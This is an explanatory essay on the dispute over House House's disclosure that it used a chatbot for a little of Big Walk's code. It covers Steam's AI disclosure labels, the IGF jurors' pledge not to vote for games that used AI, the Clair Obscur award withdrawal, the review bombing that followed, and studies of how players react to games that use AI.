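House House's reply that Steam doesn't ask explains why the game's Steam page has no AI disclosure, but not why the studio's own website didn't have one either. The website already had an FAQ, and House House had used the site in October to publish its reasons for staying off Xbox. By then it had also written an account of its AI use for the festival, so it could have told the public with a few minutes' work. The studio may have held back because it worried about normalising the technology, or it may not have thought ten lines of shadow code worth mentioning to players.

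John Walker, also of Kotaku, gave the second kind of explanation. He said that almost all of the year's best-loved games will have used LLMs in their coding, and that because everyone uses them, developers easily forget that this is the same technology they object to elsewhere. Walker disliked the practice and wanted developers to stop. But he suspected that *Big Walk* had used LLMs about as little as any of those games, and he called the reaction "a public flogging" that would demoralise a great studio and achieve little else.

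No one has named the prominent independent developers who declared AI use only to the IGF, and they have faced no controversy. House House answered the festival truthfully and faced a controversy before it had said anything to players. Other studios may well conclude that it is safest to answer vaguely on next year's form, which would be a further difficulty for anyone who wants more disclosure.

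That is a good argument against punishing a studio for what it put on a form, but it doesn't answer Parrish's complaint. She was objecting to the three months in which buyers knew nothing about the AI use. A studio that had posted the same paragraph at launch would have avoided that objection, though it might have faced others. Parrish believes most players wouldn't have minded if told at launch, but that is impossible to know now because they found out after buying the game.

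### Epic's objection, and the number of games with a label

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, thinks shops should not label games for AI. He wrote in November 2025 that an AI tag is useful in art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and in marketplaces for digital content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. He argued that it made no sense in a game shop because AI "will be involved in nearly all future production". By June 2026 he was calling the labels "really irresponsible of Valve" and a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed, as Koselke (2026) reported in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*. He criticised the labels again in October, according to Velasco (2026) in *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant*.

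Sweeney runs a competing shop and sells an engine to developers, so he has an interest in the outcome. His opponents include the composer Joris de Man, who says players have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell, who called arguing for less-informed customers "a wild stance", as The Dispute Index records. Sweeney's two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because a label can only reduce a developer's sales if some buyers care about the information on it.

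Some evidence suggests that labelled games do worse. Chen reports that they average fewer positive reviews than unlabelled games. But disclosure is also more common among games with fewer than ten reviews in total, and less common among those with more than 1,000. Obscure games by inexperienced developers would get fewer good reviews with or without a label, so the comparison can't isolate the label's effect.

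The labels are now very common. In early December 2026, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counted 18,890 released games with one, or 13.3% of the 141,649 it had checked. The share was 1.3% for games released in 2023, 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reported a separate community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which the monthly share rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. Art was the most common use, as 松本 (2026) noted in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, an article for a Japanese trade site.

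These figures come from developers' own statements, and Valve's definition of what they had to disclose included code until January 2026. The share of new games with a label then roughly doubled under a definition that leaves out most code, so AI use has, if anything, grown more than the count suggests. GaugeDB warns that a game without a disclosure may still use AI. The count includes 122,759 such games, and *Big Walk* would have been among them at any time before the dispute.

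## The jurors' pledge and its possible effect on the awards

Judges and jurors at the Independent Games Festival (IGF) could see which entrants had declared AI use, and on 9 November 2026, 19 of the jurors said publicly how they would act on that information. Their pledge leaves *Big Walk* in the competition, but small juries choose the finalists, so a few missing votes on one jury can keep a game from being chosen.

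### How a game wins an IGF award

Developers pay $75 to enter a game, or $25 for a student game, though IGF waives the fee for some applicants. The festival then assigns each game to a random set of judges who own the right hardware. Over three to five weeks, the judges play their assigned games and recommend any they think should be finalists, in any category. They can discuss the games with one another and, after finishing their own list, try any other game in the competition.

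The judges recommend games, but each award's own jury of seven to ten specialists picks the finalists. The jurors spend about another month playing the games and discussing them in private. They can see how many recommendations each game received in their category and what percentage of its assigned judges recommended it. The percentage helps lesser-known games, because famous ones attract extra recommendations from judges who seek them out. Jurors don't have to follow either figure, and they often nominate games that few judges recommended.

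Each juror nominates as many or as few games as they like, a method called approval voting. Under GDC's rules for the 2026 festival, the six games with the most nominations in a category became finalists, or eight for the Nuovo Award, which honours unconventional work. The jury then votes again, and the finalist with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

Most of the awards are worth $2,000. The biggest, the Seumas McNally Grand Prize, is worth $10,000, and the members of all the juries vote on it. Only finalists in another category can win it, so at least one small jury has to choose a game as a finalist first.

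These sums mean little to a studio that has sold two million copies of its game. Finalists also get $1,000 towards travel and a place in the festival's exhibition, which Hawking calls "priceless publicity", but *Big Walk* is already famous. An unknown developer who declared the same use of chatbots has much more to lose, and the signatories have promised to treat both games alike.

### How the pledge came about

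The signatories gave no figures for the increase in AI-assisted entries that prompted their statement. GDC counted 484 festival entries for 2025, and IGF's *28th Annual Independent Games Festival Finalist Portal* lists 790 for 2026, a rise of 63% if the two counts cover the same kinds of entry. Nobody has shown that AI caused that growth. Part of the increase the jurors noticed may also have come from a change to the entry form. The judge who described the private quarrel wrote that games "this year" had to declare any AI use, which suggests that the question was new or broader than before. If so, jurors would have seen more AI use because entrants were reporting it.

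In *The Lie-In*, a round-up of writing about games, Smith (2026) identifies that judge as Mike Cook, an AI researcher. Cook lists an affiliation with King's College London and runs PROCJAM, a game-making event that bans generative AI.

The discussion thread about *Big Walk*, which Cook saw grow from 90 comments to about 150, was partly an argument about what the festival should allow. Cook says on Possibility Space that many judges were angry at the idea of banning any kind of AI content, even art. Many others would have accepted a ban on generated art or music, but felt strongly that AI-written code was now normal and that banning it would be wrong or unworkable. Cook thought most of their reasons were very poor, and accused some colleagues of using technical language to intimidate people into silence. Cook's irritation may color this account, but it is still clear that the judges disagreed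 most over code.

The festival had left jurors free to vote by their own values, so anyone who wanted to refuse a game over AI could have done so quietly. The signatories wanted to go further, arguing that the trend deserves "stronger pushback than a vote in silence" in a statement reproduced in full in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'* (Plunkett, 2026). IGF's leadership approved the statement's release, but this did not amount to endorsing it. Refusing permission would have been awkward, since the festival had just told the same people that they could vote this way.

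### What the signatories promised, and what they asked for

Sam Barlow, who designed the detective game *Her Story*, and Austin Walker are the best-known signatories. The pledge applies equally to AI use in art, sound, marketing and code, because the signatories believe the harms they list, from ecological damage to lost work for artists, do not depend on what the AI produces.

The signatories remain jurors and can still nominate and vote for any game that didn't use AI, so the pledge can help *Big Walk*'s rivals as well as hurt *Big Walk*. It presumably covers the nominations, the vote for each winner and the Grand Prize. The juries deliberate in private, so outsiders can't check whether the signatories keep the pledge, but they have a strong reason to keep it because they signed it publicly.

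According to Popular AI, they also requested that future festivals bar any game with AI-generated work in it. If that paraphrase is exact, the request is slightly narrower than the pledge. A developer who only asked a chatbot to explain a bug has used generative AI, but the game contains nothing the chatbot made. That game would lose 19 jurors' votes this year but be eligible under the proposed rule. *Big Walk* would probably fail both tests, since House House said it had sometimes modified snippets from a chatbot and put them into the game.

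The signatories expressed solidarity with developers whose employers make them use AI, and with those who have experimented with it but "now believe they are not in our best interest". House House's statement, published hours later, put the studio close to the second group. But the pledge makes no exception for developers who change their minds, so a signatory who keeps it cannot vote for *Big Walk*.

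### Did *Big Walk* cause the pledge?

In a Bluesky post on 10 November, which Hawking quotes, Barlow wrote that *Big Walk* "was not the impetus for this discussion". Barlow said the discussion was prompted by the large number of entries with far heavier AI use, and that *Big Walk* came up as a "tricky edge case". Game Informer's LeBlanc, however, called the game a reason for the jurors' stance.

Barlow took part in the discussions, so this account of how they started deserves more weight than a one-line summary of a news story. A signatory would also prefer it, since a campaign against AI sounds better than one against a popular studio of five people. But the account matches the reason the jurors gave in their statement.

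The two descriptions are compatible if the jurors were already worried about AI entries and then had to decide how strict to be because of *Big Walk*. The signatories used one of their four points to insist that AI-generated code is no exception. They might have included that point anyway, because many judges were defending AI code in general, but the festival's longest argument had been about *Big Walk*, whose only declared AI use was in code.

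### How 19 jurors could change a result

Walker estimated that the festival has "50 or so" jurors this year, which would make the 19 signatories about 38% of the total. Hawking counted 46 jurors across six awards in 2025, so the estimate is plausible. Nobody outside the festival seems to know which juries the signatories sit on.

For 2027, IGF lists seven awards that would each have a jury: visual art, audio, design, narrative, character, the Nuovo Award and best student game. With fifty jurors, each jury would have about seven members. If the 19 signatories were spread evenly, two or three would sit on each jury, but they could also fill two juries and most of a third, with none on the other four. Any signatories on the student jury can affect *Big Walk* only through the Grand Prize, because House House can't enter the student category.

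To see how much the spread matters, suppose a jury has eight members, a game needs four nominations to become a finalist, and every signatory keeps the pledge.

| Signatories on the jury | Most nominations *Big Walk* can get | What it needs from the other jurors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Three | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Five | 3 | It cannot qualify |

With three signatories, the game needs support from 80% of the remaining jurors instead of half of the full jury, a serious handicap that a widely admired game could still overcome. With five, too few jurors would remain to give the game the support it needs.

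The threshold of four nominations is an assumption. Jurors choose from hundreds of games, and if their tastes differ enough, three nominations might suffice. *Big Walk* could then get through a jury with five signatories, but only if all three other jurors nominated it. Other games that declared AI use lose the same votes, so the pledge mainly helps games that declared none.

If the festival had picked eight jurors at random from a group of 50 that included the 19 signatories, the probability of getting exactly *k* signatories would be

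C(19, *k*) × C(31, 8 − *k*) / C(50, 8),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. This gives a chance of about 1.5% that the jury has no signatories, 77% that it has two to four, and 12% that it has five or more. On these assumptions, most juries would make things harder for *Big Walk* without ruling it out. In reality the festival picks specialists for each jury, and people in the same trade may think alike about AI. If writers were keener to sign than programmers, for instance, the narrative jury could have many signatories and the design jury few.

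To win, by contrast, a game needs only more votes than any other finalist. The pledge affects the result only if *Big Walk* loses votes it would otherwise have had. Suppose that each of the eight jurors votes for one game and that, without the pledge, *Big Walk* would beat a rival 5–3. If three jurors who would have voted for *Big Walk* signed the pledge and switched to the rival, *Big Walk* would lose 6–2. If the three signatories already preferred the rival, it would still win 5–3.

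Five signatories would limit *Big Walk* to three votes. In the final vote, it would lose if all five chose the same rival, but it could still win if they split two, two and one among other finalists. Five signatories would therefore be a bigger obstacle at the nomination stage than in the final vote, at least if nomination requires four votes.

All the jurors vote for the Grand Prize, so the distribution of signatories doesn't matter. If there are 50 jurors, *Big Walk* can get at most 31 votes. To reach 15, it would need 48% of the jurors who haven't signed, while a game without AI would need only 30% of the whole group. The obstacle may be larger, because the signatories said that some colleagues had been afraid to add their names, and some of those colleagues may vote the same way in private.

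### The third of judges who would not consider such games

Cook also wrote that a third of the judging pool would "immediately" abstain from considering a game that used AI. This figure is separate from the 38% and is one judge's estimate, whereas the 19 jurors signed their names. It refers to the 250 to 300 judges who make the first recommendations, so it would mean roughly 83 to 100 people.

These abstentions would hurt a game earlier and less visibly. If a game has 12 assigned judges and four refuse to consider it because of AI, at most eight can recommend it, and the juries will see a figure no higher than 67%. The jurors don't have to follow that figure, and they all know *Big Walk* by now. A little-known game depends on it far more, since a high percentage may be what persuades a juror to install it. By Cook's account, the judging was already over when the pledge came out, so any effect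 the abstentions had on this year's recommendations came before the pledge.

### Should the festival have a written policy?

Cook thinks it "desperately needs" one, whether for or against AI. The existing policy was unwritten and left each judge and juror to decide. Cook argues that this was unfair to entrants, who paid a fee without knowing that many of the people assessing their games, Cook included, would refuse to consider them. Developers who used AI could not have known about the pledge either, since entries closed on 13 September, eight weeks before it appeared. The 2026 rules made the fee non-refundable.

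Some judges objected that a ban would be pointless because developers could easily hide their AI use. Cook accepts that they could, but argues that a rule is still useful. With a rule, outsiders know what to expect and organisers have something to point to when they act on a violation. Getting caught also does more damage to a developer. Cook thinks House House would probably not have risked hiding its chatbot use if there had been a rule, because breaking an explicit rule would have looked far worse than the use itself, and because people who care about a community have more to lose by cheating it.

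The case for leaving the choice to jurors is that judging art is personal, as Cook concedes. The festival appoints jurors for their judgement, and they can already pass over a game for being derivative, cruel or dull without a rule against it. Discretion also lets people who disagree about AI serve on the same jury. Cook expects any policy, for or against AI, to alienate about a third of the judges, and believes the festival no longer has a single community to write a rule for.

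The jurors' discretion is also a good defence of the signatories. Cook, in a passage Smith quotes, points out that the festival asked people to draw their own lines and that "this group of people drew one", which doesn't make them extremists. One could fairly reply that 19 people drawing the same line in public comes closer to a rule than 19 private decisions would. But most of them would presumably have voted the same way without announcing it, and entrants would then have known even less about their chances.

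The complaint about fees is the easiest part to fix, and the festival could do it without taking a side. IGF could state on its public page that jurors may refuse to vote for games that use AI, and that many do. Developers could then decide whether entering was worth $75. This warning would address the unfairness Cook describes, though the signatories want more.

Other competitions have written rules, and they differ widely:

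- The BAFTA Games Awards added a section on AI to their rulebook for 2027. They aim to honour what people achieve in the final artistic result, regardless of the tools, according to WN Hub (2026), though BAFTA may ask entrants for more information.
- The Interactive Fiction Competition, for text-based games, introduced a rule in 2026 that humans must create everything the player sees, while allowing limited use of AI tools during development (IFComp's *Rules for the Competition*).
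- The ENNIE Awards, for tabletop role-playing games, reject any product made with generative AI or with an LLM's help in its visual, written or edited content. The author of Geek Native's *The ENNIEs revise their AI policy after backlash* thinks this includes spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly.

House House's use of chatbots would be compatible with BAFTA's approach and probably with the Interactive Fiction Competition's, since players never see the code. The ENNIEs' rule is much stricter, and the uncertainty over grammar checkers suggests that even a written ban can leave entrants unsure what it covers.

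### The Indie Game Awards and *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

The Indie Game Awards had the kind of rule the signatories want, and enforced it in December 2025. Comics Beat's *Indie Game Awards rescind Clair Obscur* quotes the rule from the awards' FAQ: "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination". Six One Indie runs these awards, which are separate from the IGF and from The Game Awards, a much larger ceremony that some accounts confuse them with.

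On Thursday 18 December the French studio Sandfall Interactive won Game of the Year and Debut Game for *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes. Freethought Blogs' *Irony, Thy Name is Ludd* (2025) reproduces their explanation. When submitting the game, a Sandfall representative had agreed that its developers had used no generative AI. On the day of the show, someone pointed the organisers to an old interview in which Sandfall confirmed using AI art in production. The organisers called *Clair Obscur* "a wonderful game" and acknowledged that Sandfall had since removed the images, but said the game still broke their rules. They gave the prizes to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

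The organisers acted so late because voting had closed and they had already recorded the show by the time they learned of the problem, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI?*. The rule hadn't kept the game out because they had relied on the entrant's word. But once the interview resurfaced, they could cite the rule without having to argue about how much AI was too much, which is close to what Cook says rules are for.

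House House's case differs from Sandfall's. House House says it used AI only for code, while Sandfall released its game with AI images in it. Unlike the Indie Game Awards, the IGF has no ban on AI. Most importantly, House House told the festival about its chatbot use before anyone asked in public, whereas Sandfall's declaration was wrong. The IGF therefore has no false statement or rule violation to punish, and *Big Walk* is at risk only from how individual jurors vote.

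The comparison also shows why a developer might prefer to keep quiet about using AI. Sandfall won two prizes after submitting an inaccurate form and lost them because one of its people had spoken openly to a newspaper. Windows Central's *The Indie Game Awards disqualifies Expedition 33 for AI usage* warned that strict rules could encourage silence about limited AI use. Cook's answer, that a rule makes concealment riskier, is strongest when AI use is likely to be discovered, as it can be from an image in a released game but rarely is from a few lines of code.

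### *Big Walk* at the IGF and elsewhere

The IGF had not announced by 1 December that it had disqualified *Big Walk*, although some online accounts say it did. It may be able to exclude the game. The 2026 rules let judges and jurors refuse any game at their sole discretion, and required entrants to confirm that they owned or had the rights to everything in their game. Someone who believes that chatbots copy other people's code without permission might object under the rights requirement, but no one appears to have done so formally.

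The festival will announce its finalists in January 2027 and its winners on 3 March. The absence of *Big Walk* from the January list wouldn't prove that the pledge kept it out, because most entries fail to become finalists, and outsiders can't tell how close the game came without vote counts for each jury. A nomination, however, would show that enough jurors on at least one panel were willing to vote for it.

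Other awards bodies have continued to honour *Big Walk*. The game received four nominations at The Game Awards but was not nominated for Game of the Year, although Marshall had called it a contender five days before the nominations were announced. The voters may have objected to House House's use of chatbots, or they may have preferred other games.

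## How players and critics reacted

Within hours of House House's statement on 10 November, hundreds of people had posted negative reviews of *Big Walk* on Steam, and some were asking for refunds. But slightly more than half of reviewers that day recommended the game, and by the next day positive reviews outnumbered negative ones five to one.

### Steam reviews before and after the disclosure

Anyone who owns a game on Steam can review it with a thumbs up or thumbs down and some text. *『Big Walk』デバッグへのAI使用公表でSteamに低評価相次ぐ。一方、批判は行き過ぎとの声* (失野, 2026), an article for a Japanese trade site, gives the review counts for the day of the disclosure and the day after. Vaporlens' automatically compiled *Big Walk Review Summary* includes a snapshot from the day after launch, which is the closest thing to a baseline.

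| Period | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to 5 August | 964 | 156 | 86.1% |
| 10 November | 426 | 366 | 53.8% |
| 11 November | 652 | 130 | 83.4% |

The counts confirm reports that more than half of the reviews on the day of the disclosure were positive, though the majority was slim. Steam labels a score of 40 to 69% "Mixed" and one of 80% or more "Very Positive", so the reviews of 10 November alone would have been rated "Mixed" and those of 11 November "Very Positive". The counts also support GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics*, which reported on 12 November that the reviews were recovering.

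On 11 November, negative reviews fell by 64% and positive ones rose by 53%. If the positive reviews had stayed at 426, the positive share would still have recovered to about 77%, so most of the improvement came from the protest fading. Some of the extra positive reviews were probably a counter-protest, since 失野 found reviewers giving the game a thumbs up while arguing that the criticism had gone too far. News of the game's Golden Joystick prize may also have helped.

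It is harder to say how far the reviews fell from their usual level, because the August snapshot covers only the first two days on sale, when players were complaining about crashes, voice-chat settings and the lack of matchmaking with strangers. House House may have fixed some of these problems by November.

The overall score probably changed very little. The two days brought 1,078 positive reviews and 496 negative ones. If *Big Walk* already had 20,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, these reviews would have lowered its score to 88.4%. Steam also shows a score for the past 30 days, which is much more sensitive to new reviews. Jay described this 30-day score as having "plunged".

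### Refunds

Nobody has published a figure for refunds. GamesRadar+ reported on 10 November that many refunds were coming in but gave no number, and Jay reported that players were demanding refunds on discussion boards however long they had played. Those demands may not have led to refunds, because Steam normally gives them only to buyers who bought the game within the past two weeks and have played it for less than two hours. The two million copies of *Big Walk* sold in its first eight weeks were all well past the two-week limit, so those buyers would have needed Valve to make an exception.

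Players had also talked about refunds before anyone knew about the chatbot. Vaporlens classed 117 launch reviews as showing an intention to get a refund, and the complaints it lists from that time are technical. A few angry posts in November are not enough to show that the disclosure caused an unusual number of returns.

### Did Steam treat the reviews as off topic?

Valve has two defences against review bombing, the posting of many negative reviews in a short time as a protest. One is a graph of each game's reviews over time, which lets shoppers see a sudden spike and look up its cause. Valve added it in 2017, after users attacked *Firewatch* because its developer had acted against a popular YouTuber. TechPowerUp reported that *Firewatch*'s recent score had dropped from "Very Positive" to "Mixed", and that some users had changed old positive reviews to negative ones.

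The second defence, from 2019, changes the score itself. Software flags unusual review activity, and Valve's staff look into it. If they decide the reviews are about something unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game, they mark the whole period as off topic. The reviews stay on the page but don't count towards the score unless a user chooses to include them. Steam shows the filter on game pages as "Excluding Off-topic Review Activity".

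No report says that Valve did this for *Big Walk*, and the decision would have been difficult. When Valve introduced the rule, it said it would treat protests about copy protection as off topic because the typical player doesn't care much about the subject. One could argue that the typical player doesn't care much about ten lines of shadow code either. But Valve also asks developers to disclose AI content so that customers can consider it, which suggests that Valve thinks AI is relevant to a purchase. Marking the two days as off topic would also have removed more than twice as many positive reviews as negative ones.

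Review bombing is hard to define precisely enough for a computer to detect. In *Defusing the Bomb*, a master's thesis on Steam, Ribeiro (2026) trained a program to detect incidents from changes in reviewers' timing, wording and behaviour. The best version achieved an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 would mean catching every incident with no false alarms. The most useful signals were a shift in what reviewers wrote about, a change in the pace of reviews and a concentration of negative reviews. On 10 November, *Big Walk* had at least the shift in topic and the concentration of negative reviews, although most reviewers were still recommending it.

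### What the reviews can tell us about players

The 366 negative reviews of 10 November amount to about one for every 5,500 copies sold. This ratio doesn't measure the share of buyers who objected, because most players never review anything and people who bought the game for the Switch 2 or PlayStation 5 can't review it on Steam. Players often post reviews because they feel strongly, and a public dispute prompts people with strong views on both sides to do so.

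The reviews also exclude people who didn't buy the game because of the news. Parrish, who had not yet played *Big Walk*, told her Kotaku colleagues that the disclosure had removed her urgency to round up friends to try it. If many people felt the same way, House House lost sales.

It is also hard to tell from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down why a reviewer chose it. 失野 describes one negative reviewer who thought the game was good, and best with about four people, but wanted to decide before buying whether to give money to a company that uses AI. Another had enjoyed playing with friends but no longer trusted the studio. A positive reviewer criticised House House for using generative AI while supporting its opponents, but recommended the game anyway because they found it wonderful. All three may have agreed about the game and the studio, and disagreed only about the purpose of a review.

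The review counts still matter to a developer because shoppers read them. GameDiscoverCo surveyed about 3,800 committed Steam players in June and July 2026 and found that 40.5% always check reviews. Those players had responded to things like online giveaways, so they aren't a cross-section of Steam's customers either.

### Why House House drew particular anger

House House was known for working slowly by hand and for taking political stands that cost it money. Many of its admirers took this as a sign of how the studio thought games should be made, and assumed that it would not use AI. Few players would have been surprised to learn that a large publisher had used a chatbot.

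Some had also recommended the game to others on that assumption. The streamer Nick Reineke, whose post Jay reproduces, has a policy of not covering games that use AI. Reineke was "furious" at having streamed *Big Walk* without knowing, and accused House House of "knowingly lying about AI disclosure". There is no sign that the studio lied, since it had never publicly claimed to be free of AI and Valve's rule probably didn't require it to declare this use. But some players may have thought it had broken a rule, because GamesRadar+ told readers that Steam requires a label if AI was involved.

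Critics repeatedly accused House House of inconsistency. Less than four weeks earlier, the studio had announced that it would keep the game off Microsoft's Xbox consoles in support of the Palestinian-led boycott, and critics asked how it could be so principled about one technology company and so relaxed about another. But a studio can support that boycott without having any view on chatbots. The objection would be stronger if House House had used a product from Microsoft or from OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker in which Microsoft is a major investor. House House has not named the chatbot it used.

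The stronger charge of inconsistency is that House House says generative AI is harming games and the world, but has used it itself. The positive reviewer 失野 describes made this point, and the studio more or less conceded it by apologising to people whose standards it had not met. This kind of inconsistency is common, and it doesn't make the studio wrong about AI, just as people who think flying is bad for the climate aren't wrong because they sometimes fly.

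Critics who disliked the AI use disagreed about what the consequences should be. Carolyn Petit of Kotaku, who had been playing the game with friends the night before the news, called such AI tools "stolen labor no matter how you cut it" and said that *Big Walk* should not receive honours at the IGF. But Petit doubted that House House deserved to be "crucified in the court of public opinion".

House House's defenders thought the reaction was out of proportion. Jay called it "deranged", compared it to earlier online campaigns for moral purity, and thought the studio's apology was grovelling and would only encourage similar reactions. Cliff Bleszinski, the lead designer of the original *Gears of War* trilogy, wrote that many if not all developers use AI and that "no one can/wants to admit it now" because of such attacks. He gave no evidence that AI use is so widespread, but it is plausible that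 the attacks discourage developers from admitting to it. Players who punish inconsistency most harshly also give studios a reason not to take positions, because a studio with no public principles could have made the same disclosure without anyone calling it a hypocrite.

### How players treated other games that used AI

Players have been much harsher on games where they could see or hear the AI. *Vapor World: Over the Mind* is a Soulslike, a demanding action game in the style of *Dark Souls*. More than 100,000 people had wishlisted it on Steam before the South Korean studio ALIVE released an unfinished version on 18 August 2026. A day later, only 25% of its reviews were positive, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. Players complained that the AI voices and cutscenes were ugly and obvious, not that ALIVE had hidden its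 use of AI, which it had disclosed on Steam. The director, Young Kim, accepted that if the game looked as though nobody had made an effort, this was "a fair reading of what is on screen".

Games that visibly use AI can still succeed. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) called *ARC Raiders*, an online shooter with generated voices, a "smash hit". Its Swedish developer, Embark Studios, recorded actors and trained a system on their voices to generate lines. Players can point at any object and have their character call it out, so each new item needs many short lines, and Embark said that calling the actors back for every change was not feasible. In GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges “Really Fair Criticism”*, published a week before the *Big Walk* dispute, executive producer Aleksander Grøndal accepted that some of the objections were fair.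 *Slotbound*, which one developer made with generative AI, grossed over $1 million in its first week, before Steam's cut, so many buyers either didn't know about the AI or didn't mind it enough to stay away.

Other cases had little to do with the quality of AI content in a game. The makers of *Party Animals*, a multiplayer brawler, announced a $75,000 contest for AI-made videos, and its Steam rating fell from "Very Positive" to "Mostly Negative" in under 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *Party Animals hit with Steam review bombing as AI slop*. The studio apologised. Woods's *For The First Time In It's History, InZoi Is Facing More Negative* reported that *InZoi*, a life simulation, had more negative reviews than positive ones for the first time after its publisher, Krafton, listed the ways the developers had used generative AI. *InZoi* was already losing players, so the list may have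 set off a decline in goodwill that was coming anyway. It is the closest parallel to *Big Walk*, because in both cases a developer's own account of its AI use started the argument. *Big Walk* fared better, perhaps because its players liked it more or because it used much less AI.

### What studies have found about AI labels

These games all made the news. Researchers have also compared large numbers of ordinary games on Steam, and they agree that those with an AI disclosure do worse. They have had much less success showing that the disclosure is the reason.

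In *AI in Games*, an analysis for the data company Game Oracle, Burton (2025) estimated that a Steam game with an AI disclosure gets about 53% fewer reviews than a similar game without one. Burton used review counts as a stand-in for sales, which Valve doesn't publish. The sample was 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, excluding free-to-play titles, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The gap seemed smallest for solo developers, who struggle to get noticed anyway, and largest for established studios, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. If so, a studio as well known as House House had more to lose than most from an AI label at launch.

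Review counts are at best a rough guide to sales. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz uses a common rule of thumb of 30 copies sold per review and warns that the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The rule does not work during a controversy. Applying it to the 1,574 reviews of *Big Walk* posted on 10 and 11 November would give sales of about 47,000 copies, but many of those reviewers had owned the game for months.

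The largest study of players' opinions is *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* by Bazzaz and Cooper (2026). They collected 508,192 English-language reviews and compared games that disclosed generative AI with games tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules the designers wrote. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3% of the time. Free games account for much of that gap. Among paid games, like *Big Walk*, the rates were 78.9% and 86.9%.

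Bazzaz and Cooper then adjusted for price, whether the game was unfinished and how long the reviewer had played. The odds of a recommendation were still 37% lower for the AI games, which would reduce a recommendation rate of 86% to about 80%. These adjustments leave out many other factors. Players vote to apply the procedural tag, so a game needs some fans to get it, whereas developers have to declare AI use even in a game that hardly anyone likes. The comparison may therefore make AI games look worse than they would beside typical games of the same budget.

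Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game. Most negative reviews of these games were therefore about something else, though poor art or stilted voices may have bothered the reviewers without their naming AI as the cause.

Two other papers show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a label. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026), Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic searched negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for 70 labelled games and 17.2% for 19 unlabelled ones, but the uncertainty range for the difference was about −3 to +13 percentage points, so there may be no difference. Their list also included words such as "lazy" and "soulless", which reviewers use about bad games of all kinds. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that labelled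 games scored 11.9 points lower than a control group, but warns against reading this as an effect of disclosure. Every game in the control group scored above 80%, and half scored at least 97.8%, so almost any other set of games would have scored lower.

None of these researchers tracked a game before and after its players learned about the AI, as *Big Walk*'s players did. Their labelled games also tend to contain AI that players can notice. Bazzaz, Cooper and a third coder sorted 600 reviews by theme and found that the main complaint was that AI content looked careless and suggested that the developers hadn't put in the work. Complaints about AI-written code were relatively rare and concerned games that were visibly broken. *Big Walk*'s players had spent three months with the shadow fix, apparently without noticing anything wrong. Those who turned against the game in November were therefore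 objecting to how House House had made it, or to not having been told.

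## Whether a small amount of AI use should count

The dispute over *Big Walk* is about whether a studio is wrong to ask a chatbot for help, and whether the amount of help matters. In Parrish's staff conversation, two Kotaku writers agreed on the first question but disagreed on the second. John Walker, who dislikes any such use, thought House House was getting a public flogging, while Carolyn Petit wanted "an expectation of zero AI usage on any level".

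### The jurors' reasons

In their statement, which Plunkett reproduced, the 19 signatories say that generative AI damages the environment, locally and worldwide, and hurts working developers and artists economically. They also say it harms its users' minds, degrades an "increasingly fragile information landscape" and weakens workers in creative fields. They believe it does this harm whether it produces music, writing, art or code. They make no exception for code because programming is "a creative discipline whose labour deserves the same respect" as the rest of game-making, and because AI companies trained their models on programmers' past work without consent.

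The signatories argue that the kind of output makes no difference. This is a good answer to the judges who would have banned generated art and allowed generated code, but it doesn't answer someone who would allow ten lines of code but not ten thousand. A litre of petrol does the same damage whether the driver is going to work or to the beach, but two litres do twice as much. The signatories refuse to vote for games that use AI "in any capacity", which also rules out small amounts. To justify this, they need to argue further that the way companies trained the models makes every use wrong, that small uses make larger ones normal, or that people can keep to a total ban more easily than to a limit.

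It would be unfair, though, to test their list only against the effects of ten lines, because their target is a practice, and they concede that "change does not come at the individual level". A studio that joins a practice can be responsible for part of its harm in two ways. It contributes to the total in proportion to its own use, and it sets an example, whose effect depends on how many people notice and how much they admire the studio. House House's contribution is tiny by any plausible estimate, but its example could matter more, because few studios of five people are as widely admired.

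### How much electricity the questions used

Energy is the easiest of the five harms to quantify. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the electricity AI systems use per task and adjusts them to count the same equipment. A short chatbot answer takes about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. Reasoning models, which produce long hidden working before they reply, take about 4.7 Wh per answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34, though that figure comes mostly from a single modelling study. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists benchmark results ranging from 0.21 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to 20.9 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

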